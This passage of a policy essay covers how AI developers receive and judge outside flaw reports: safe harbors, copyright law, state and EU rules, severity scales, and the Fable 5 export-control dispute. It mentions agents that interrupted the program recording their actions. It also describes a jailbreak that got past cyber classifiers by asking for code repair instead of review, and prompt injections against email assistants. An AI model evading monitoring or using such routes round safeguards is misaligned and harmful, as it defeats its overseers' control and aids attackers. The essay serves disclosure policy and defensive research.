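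The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. A company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court. Under this promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, give them a transparent way to appeal, and restore any accounts it had wrongly suspended. It also couldn't restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

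Both promises would cover testing for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so they would protect someone testing for hate speech or bias as well as someone looking for a data leak. In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

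The paper suggests two ways for a company to tell researchers from attackers. One is to let universities, government bodies or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and would answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Using intermediaries would spread the work of checking applicants, but a company could still choose a few friendly partners and exclude its critics.

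The other way is to let the company keep suspending suspicious accounts and review each decision afterwards. The company would publish its criteria, reply within a fixed time and give reasons, and ideally independent reviewers would check the outcome. Researchers would lose some time, but they wouldn't need to belong to an approved institution.

The evidence that existing policies were inadequate is fairly strong. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. Several companies had safe harbors for traditional security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't rely much on their protection.

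The paper has weaker evidence that these policies stopped people from doing research. It draws on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to test AI systems. The authors acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who was too afraid to start. They also point to more than 100 social media researchers who said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk.

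OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Other companies were slower, and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

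Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt activities from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, academics and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported an exemption for research into whether AI is trustworthy. The Register advised against it, and the Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on her advice.

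Her reasons were better for researchers than the result. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024) concludes that an exemption was unnecessary, because section 1201 probably didn't prohibit the research in the first place. The Register considered three barriers that a tester might get past:

- **Logins.** Breaking into a login system could violate section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is using a valid password, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even without the owner's permission.
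- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A user gets past one by waiting, and a program that waits longer after each error is trying to obey the limit. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
- **Safeguards.** A measure that controls access normally requires something like a key. A safeguard lets through an almost endless variety of prompts from anyone. The system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the jailbreak doesn't disable or remove anything.

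The Register also thought that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' main problem, since companies could still close their accounts, and she quoted the safe-harbor paper on this point. Nobody had given her a specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. One study had tested Baidu's chatbot Ernie only lightly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but it didn't mention section 1201 as a reason. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his project.

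The Register of Copyrights noted that researchers had published many jailbreaks of closed products without apparent trouble. This is a fair criticism of the evidence that section 1201 deters research, although research that never happened is hard to document. The published work suggests that fear of section 1201 wasn't stopping the field as a whole, but it doesn't show how many people had chosen safer topics. The Register was also concerned that an exemption could backfire by implying that any research it left out was illegal.

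The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US government on communications policy, agreed with most of this but supported an exemption. It thought a jailbreak could violate section 1201 by making a model reveal standing instructions that its developer had trained it to keep secret. NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them.

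In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, Geiger and Chopra welcome the Register's reasoning. (Geiger had argued for the exemption at the Copyright Office's hearings.) They note that a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the decision. But a court might read the law differently, and the decision doesn't protect anyone from a claim under the CFAA. Someone who breaks encryption to study an AI system for a purpose other than security probably still violates section 1201.

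The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the next round of petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027. The resulting exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The case for an AI exemption would be much stronger if it named a few projects that researchers had dropped on a lawyer's advice.

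### HackerOne's standard promise

A company can promise not to sue researchers without a change in the law. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text for this promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them over authorised research.

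Under the guidance in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw protection retroactively. Protection should apply from the start of the research, not from when the finder submits a report. These rules address the problem that Longpre and colleagues found at Meta and Anthropic. But if the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne only tells them to look to common best practices and doesn't provide an arbitrator.

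The promise also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose the firm that sells the email assistant promises not to sue, and a researcher sends the assistant hidden instructions to see whether it leaks mail. The AI developer whose model the firm rents is not bound by that promise and might treat the test as a breach of its own terms.

HackerOne applies its older safe harbor, which covers traditional security research, to every new programme unless the company opts out. Companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor. Those that do get a badge on their HackerOne page, but HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement or guidance. The announcement mentions Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense only as HackerOne customers.

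Anthropic's own disclosure policy at the time, which it replaced in May, was narrower. CyberScoop reported that the policy defined good-faith research as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and allowed only the steps needed to prove it existed. Those limits suit a bug like curl's, but a researcher who wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice needs many more attempts and may not be looking for a vulnerability.

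### State bills and researchers who use AI

Many researchers now use AI models to look for flaws in other software. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, considers how ten bills from seven states might affect them. Four of the bills were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills don't regulate researchers or create new offences for them, but they don't contain a safe harbor for them either.

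Disclose.io expects any harm to be indirect. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and most of the bills include cyberattacks among those risks. A developer could respond by making its models refuse more security questions, even from people who have permission to test the system they are asking about. Disclose.io presents this as an inference. It acknowledges that developers' models were already refusing such requests before the bills existed, so it would be hard to attribute a particular refusal to a new law.

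States differ in which cyberattacks they cover. Michigan's bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model. California's law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks by a person who uses AI for help but may include scans by a tool that tests a client's network by itself. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as unauthorised, so a test that the system's owner has approved doesn't count. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states, although the definition doesn't oblige a developer to let the tester use its model.

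Ordinary security testing causes far less harm than the threshold in any of these bills. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io worries that developers will restrict any skill that could in theory contribute to such a disaster, including finding flaws in software.

### Would attackers claim to be researchers?

A legal safe harbor for good-faith testing would do little to protect attackers who call themselves researchers, though it would give them a reason to do so. Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on what testers did, which the testers would have to justify afterwards, in court if necessary. Someone who sold stolen data or hid a flaw from the company would not be protected. HackerOne likewise excludes research done for extortion. The company would give up only the right to sue people who had followed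 its rules, and it has little to gain from suing them.

Protecting researchers' accounts is riskier, because a company that judges conduct afterwards can't take back a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. However, the proposal doesn't require companies to turn off their safeguards for researchers, and the appeals option still lets them suspend an account first and investigate later.

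Suppose a company suspends 50 researchers and 20 attackers in a month, and all of them appeal. If the reviewers judge nine out of ten cases in each group correctly, they will restore the accounts of 45 researchers and two attackers who would otherwise stay locked out. Restoring the two attackers' accounts hardly matters if the accounts can only be used to produce insults, but it matters a great deal if they can be used to get help with biological weapons. Even then, a determined attacker might have opened a new account anyway, as Southen did.

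Companies can reasonably require advance approval for researchers who test the most dangerous subjects, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their biology bounties. But vetting everyone who wants to test a chatbot for bias would exclude many useful people and prevent little harm. A company could promise not to sue any good-faith tester while varying the level of account protection by subject.

### What the law requires of developers

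Governments have so far imposed duties on developers more readily than they have protected finders. A law can require a developer to report incidents to the government, to let outsiders assess its models, or to accept reports of flaws from anyone who finds them. Most of the laws in the table impose only the incident-reporting duty in full.

| Law | Reporting incidents | Admitting assessors | Accepting outsiders' reports |
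|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not required, but large developers must describe any third-party role | Only a way for users to contact the developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required, but large developers must describe any third-party role | Only a way for users to contact the developer |
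| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Required | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Not among its main duties |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report | The Commission can evaluate models; companies that sign the Code also agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions | No general duty; the Code suggests reporting channels |
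| EU Cyber Resilience Act | First warning within 24 hours, since 11 September 2026 | An outside body must check some types of product | Required from 11 December 2027 |

The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones. New York's law covers a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build on other developers' models aren't covered. The firm behind the email assistant would therefore have no duties under the New York law, even if its own code caused a leak.

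#### Duties to report incidents

California's rules concern very serious events. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists serious harm caused by tampering with a model, an actual catastrophe, and a loss of control that injures someone or causes major property damage. The law also covers a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. This might include the agents in the earlier example that interrupted the program recording their actions.

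New York gives developers less time to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. But the public may learn little from these reports. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the regulator will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year from 2028.

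In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that kill people or badly disrupt critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which a developer can sign to show that it complies, sets the deadline for a first report at two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

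The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. A finder's good-faith test doesn't count as exploitation, so it doesn't trigger these deadlines.

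EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, probably wouldn't have triggered any of these duties, because Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. A universal jailbreak probably wouldn't either if a researcher reported it before anyone misused it. These laws require developers to tell governments about harm and attacks in progress, but most outside finders are trying to report flaws before either occurs.

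#### Duties to admit assessors

California and New York both considered mandatory outside audits but dropped them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* explains that this date would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed this requirement before the final version.

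Large developers in California must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how third parties were involved, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical transparency reports. A developer can comply by reporting that no third party took part, though this might embarrass it.

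Illinois went further and required yearly audits. But this requirement doesn't give uninvited researchers the right to examine a model or protect them if they test it.

The AI Act doesn't require developers to hire outside assessors. As Longpre and colleagues noted of the 2024 text, a developer has to document its "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so internal testing alone can be enough. A company that signs the stricter Code of Practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early for suitable evaluators and found none.

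A signatory also agrees to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against these evaluators by taking legal action or restricting their access, as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. Publishing under an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.

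These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, because they protect evaluators from both lawsuits and suspension. But they apply only to evaluators the company has accepted under criteria it writes itself. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused to sign when it appeared in 2025.

#### Duties to accept reports from outsiders

A developer can satisfy the contact requirement in California and New York with an email address. Neither state's rule on transparency reports requires the developer to investigate a flaw or tell the finder what happened. California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents directly to its Office of Emergency Services. This could help a finder whom a developer had ignored, but only after something very serious had happened. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who raise concerns, but not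 finders who work outside the company.

In the EU, the Code of Practice mentions anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as ways for a developer to learn about problems after release, but signatories can choose other methods.

The Cyber Resilience Act contains the clearest duties. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities, and deal with vulnerabilities without delay. Finders who would rather not approach the manufacturer can report to a national cybersecurity team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

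How much this helps with AI depends on how a company delivers its product. If the email assistant is an app that people install, the Act covers the app and any servers the firm built that the app needs to work. If people use the assistant only through a website, the Act generally doesn't apply. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber attacker could exploit, so a flaw that leaks private mail would fit far better than one that produces a biased answer or allows a jailbreak in the user's own session. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for a chatbot on a website therefore still depends on the developer's own policy, even in Europe.

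## Who decides whether a flaw is real and how serious it is

Anyone who receives a flaw report has to judge whether the product behaves as the finder describes, whether that behaviour breaches a policy, and how much harm it could do. Vendors usually make all three judgements themselves, even though they have an interest in the answers.

Whether the behaviour occurs is a question of fact, best answered by running a test. Agreement among reviewers is a poor substitute. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check possible software bugs. More than 80 agents, including some whose job was to find fault, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a certain flaw. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

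Whether the behaviour breaches a policy depends on what the developer promised and what people can reasonably expect without a promise. Estimating how much harm it could do requires predicting who will use the flaw and who will suffer. A chatbot that swears after an hour of persuasion may breach its developer's policy without hurting anyone. But if a developer never claimed that its hiring model was fair, a biased model may deny many people jobs and still not breach any written policy.

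### Why CVSS scores fit poorly

CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, covers only how much harm a flaw can do, and it works badly for many AI flaws. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines the Base metrics, which produce the main score, as qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. This is reasonable for curl's password bug, which does the same thing on every computer. But a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain a dangerous technique can do much less harm once anyone can find the same explanation with a web search.

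CVSS also measures harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that exposes no data and disrupts no system would score zero, even if it taught the user to make a nerve agent. Spring and colleagues had the opposite problem with the weakness in gradient descent, which got the maximum score because of its worst possible use.

An analyst can adjust a CVSS score with further metrics, for example if attackers have begun to exploit the flaw. But CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate, or for how much a model's help adds to what an attacker could already do. Scores can differ even for prompt injections that leak data, which fit CVSS better. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database, for example, gave EchoLeak different scores.

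### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

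Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the classifiers. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for flaws.

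Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called the administration. It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

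On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone that evening.

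The two sides give different accounts of the calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and received no details in the first call.

They also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that it unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the jailbreak narrow. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government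 withdrew every model with a weakness like this, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Moussouris thought the researchers hadn't bypassed a safeguard, because repairing code and testing the repairs is what defenders need a model to do. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By her account, her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is good evidence that defenders value these models but weak evidence about the jailbreak.

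Officials didn't accept Moussouris as a neutral judge. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her may have made the dispute worse. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The government's neutrality was also open to question because it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier that year after a dispute over a Pentagon contract, although Sacks denied any connection.

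On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. His department had first assessed "diversion risks", a phrase quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, which the system then passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

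Anthropic had also tested its claim about weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too.

Amazon's public account is brief. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon Web Services, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards. She thinks the most important aim of such safeguards is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. She didn't say how serious Amazon had considered the original jailbreak.

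Hardly anyone disputed that Fable 5 had produced the repairs in Amazon's report. It is less clear whether this breached a policy. Fable 5 refused a request in one form and complied with much the same request in another, so the researchers got past a safeguard. But Anthropic says the safeguard was blocking this kind of work only as a precaution.

The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and few outsiders have read Amazon's report. The comparison also covers only what Fable 5 did in that report. Officials had most reason to fear that the same approach would lead Fable 5 to flaws no other model could find, and tests on known and planted flaws can't show whether it would have.

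### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

The dispute might have been easier to resolve if the two sides had shared a scale for severity. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
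|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | For how many tasks or targets does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
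| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

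Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or if attackers could combine it with another one. This limits how far a vendor can downplay a result at the end, though the vendor still has plenty of discretion in choosing the four scores.

Because the assessor adds the scores, a jailbreak that gives attackers a little help can get the same total as one that gives them a lot, if the first is easier to find and use. The option to raise the level partly corrects for this. Publishing a jailbreak also raises its severity score, because it becomes easier to discover. That is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but a vendor shouldn't delay a fix because the finder kept the jailbreak private.

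Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free library that many Java programs use. Log4Shell lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives its CVSS score as 10. If no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it then would count as severe, because it would have given an attacker a great advantage. A jailbreak that makes a model do the same thing today is CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

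CVSS rates Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j library, while CJS rates a jailbreak that helps someone find that flaw. The two scores therefore don't conflict, and Log4Shell's CVSS score hasn't fallen to zero.

### Should a harm available elsewhere count as no harm?

It makes sense to compare what a jailbreak provides with what attackers already have, because blocking help they can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them and takes the same help away from defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the new classifier was sending routine defensive work to a weaker model. She wrote that most organisations that need this help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

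But a developer's own products can set the baseline. Five of the eight models that matched Fable 5's demonstration were Anthropic's. A developer could release a risky ability in one model and then treat it as harmless in the next. Similarly, if several developers' models all give the same dangerous help, each developer can score its own jailbreak as zero and leave it unfixed, even though attackers would lose that help if every developer blocked it.

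Some attackers will also give up instead of switching. If 1,000 people would misuse a model through a jailbreak, and 900 of them would move to another model after a fix, the fix still stops 100. A better baseline would give full weight only to help that nobody can withdraw, such as a published manual or a model people have already downloaded. Help from another company's hosted model should count for less, because that company can block it too.

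The comparison with other chatbots makes little sense when the victim is the user. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot hurts the person who follows it, even if another chatbot would have given the same advice. Anthropic proposes its scale only for cyberattacks, and other developers shouldn't extend it to all harmful answers.

0DIN, the Mozilla programme that buys reports of AI flaws, has a rival scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more models and more vendors' products. Under CJS, the same fact could lower the capability gain, because an attacker could get the help from any of those products. 0DIN's scale is a better guide to how much work vendors have to do, and CJS to what a fix by one vendor would achieve.

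A score of zero is most useful as advice about urgency. It doesn't mean that the safeguard worked, and the same technique might give an attacker much more help when the developer releases a stronger model. A developer may also act on a flaw that scores zero. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, yet Anthropic trained a classifier to block it while negotiating with the government to lift the controls.

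### Vendors' own grades and an independent panel

Anthropic has published its severity scale, so outsiders can at least dispute a score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often grade jailbreaks by criteria that finders can't see, and that one developer may barely react to a finding that another would put in its top category. Developers also tend to advertise how well their models withstand attack, which gives them a reason to play down successful attacks.

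A vendor can also use a narrow definition to exclude a reported flaw. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition makes severity part of what counts as a jailbreak, so it excludes minor ones. By the end of June, Anthropic was using the word more broadly and distinguished minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks.

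Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The company would still have the final say, but its leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include those decisions in published statistics.

Cattell and colleagues would take the final say on whether a flaw exists away from the vendor. Their process has six steps:

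1. The finder submits one or more examples and explains how they contradict the model card.
2. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim. If they don't, it rejects the report on technical grounds.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contradicts the model's stated intent. It can also ask for more data or reject the report as statistically unsound.
4. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the finder can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.
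5. The panel can ask for the vendor's evidence. If the evidence is too sensitive to show the finder, the panel can review it privately.
6. If the evidence doesn't refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw, and the vendor begins work on it.

For example, if the vendor of a malware detector rejected a report as statistically unsound, the panel could check that claim against customer data that the finder can't see.

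The panel would also handle harms that the model card doesn't mention. It would first decide whether the use that led to the harm was common. If so, it would consider how severe and widespread the harm was and ask the vendor about any technical limits. It could then recommend a temporary protection, a change to the card or a public warning.

In software security, MITRE already handles disputes over CVE numbers, and the bounty websites HackerOne and Bugcrowd have their own procedures for finders who disagree with a vendor. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and vendors to resolve most AI cases without an adjudication panel, as they do with software flaws. They suggest that expert panels from proposed AI audits could also adjudicate disputes, but that leaves open who would appoint and pay the adjudicators.

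Except for uses missing from the card, the panel would mainly decide whether a flaw exists, not how severe it is. The main disagreement about Fable 5 was over severity, so the panel would have needed something like the CJS scale to help there.

### What the DEF CON trial tested

Cattell and colleagues planned to try out their process, including the independent panel, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where participants looked for flaws in the language model OLMo. But McGregor and colleagues describe a panel from the vendor's side, with members from the Allen Institute for AI, which had developed OLMo, and from its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers acted as ombudspeople, taking the participants' perspective and helping them discuss their reports with the panel.

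The panel asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. These correspond closely to questions of harm, fact and breach. The reviewers made the quickest checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed.

The evidence was comparatively easy to check because the software had recorded every prompt and answer. Spot checks showed that several participants' arguments didn't match their own data. Participants couldn't label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their assessments in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider adding such labels the most powerful improvement the organisers could make. The automatic scoring tools they tried caused confusion that outweighed their usefulness.

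Judging harm was harder, because whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user had asked for it. Some content, such as certain pictures of religious figures, is illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel could consult legal experts, and its members sometimes had to look things up, such as whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. The panel probably managed partly because the participants were all hackers with similar experience. The general public would send a much wider range of reports.

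McGregor and colleagues conclude that a vendor that cannot judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This is reasonable for a specialised product. But people already ask general chatbots about law and medicine, and a vendor could use the same reasoning to avoid hiring anyone who understands those subjects.

The trial showed that a panel with several experts in the room can handle 200 reports in two days. It is much weaker evidence of how a panel would handle disputes, because the organisers had deliberately made claims that OLMo couldn't meet, they wanted participants to find flaws, and the prize fund was only $10,000. A company with a new product on sale would have stronger reasons to reject a report, and the panel's independence would matter most then.

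### Objections to outside panels

An outside panel would cost money, and AI has made it easy to send in reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, fewer than 5 percent of the reports to curl's bounty were valid by the time it closed. HackerOne paused another programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, in March 2026 because AI had led to more reports than the reviewers could handle.

If a vendor rejected 950 of 1,000 reports and finders appealed one in ten of those rejections, the panel would have 95 cases from one vendor. Cattell and colleagues expected a light workload, but they wrote before AI-generated reports became such a problem. A panel could accept only appeals that include a reproducible demonstration, or charge a fee that it returns to finders who win. A fee would discourage some people with genuine findings, so requiring a demonstration seems better, with an exception for rare but very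 dangerous behaviour.

A panel would also take time. Only about a day passed between Amazon's first calls and the order to suspend Fable 5, too little time for most panels to meet, let alone run tests. A vendor could block a dangerous technique first and let the panel decide later whether to keep the block. That might have suited Fable 5's new classifier, since defenders suffer much of the harm from its false alarms.

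Confidential evidence is a harder problem. The panel might see customers' data or a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Withholding evidence from the finder also puts them at a disadvantage, because they can't respond to it. The panel could at least tell the finder what kind of evidence the vendor had supplied and why it was convincing.

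Expertise doesn't settle disagreements about values. A panel can establish how often an image generator shows women as doctors, but people may still disagree about how often it should. Cattell and colleagues note that a decision may violate one of a model's aims while serving another. Someone still has to write the policy, even if a panel applies it consistently and publishes its reasons.

The choice of panel members could become political too, as the reaction to Moussouris shows. Officials would find it harder to dismiss a standing panel than an expert chosen by the company if they had accepted the panel's members before any dispute began. But the panel still couldn't overrule a government. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order against Anthropic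 and that the law didn't require them to.

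## Reporting a flaw that affects several developers

If the same hidden text can hijack email assistants from several companies, a fix by one vendor protects only that vendor's customers. Whoever found the flaw usually has to tell the other companies too. That means working out which products share the flaw, looking for a reporting channel at each company and filling in a different form every time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

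The first vendor to receive a report could pass it on to competitors, but it would have to use staff time to protect their customers and admit to them that its own product had failed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

A non-disclosure agreement sometimes stops the finder from telling anyone else. The agreement for Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from revealing a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has signed could warn a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyberattack jailbreaks is better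 because it explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

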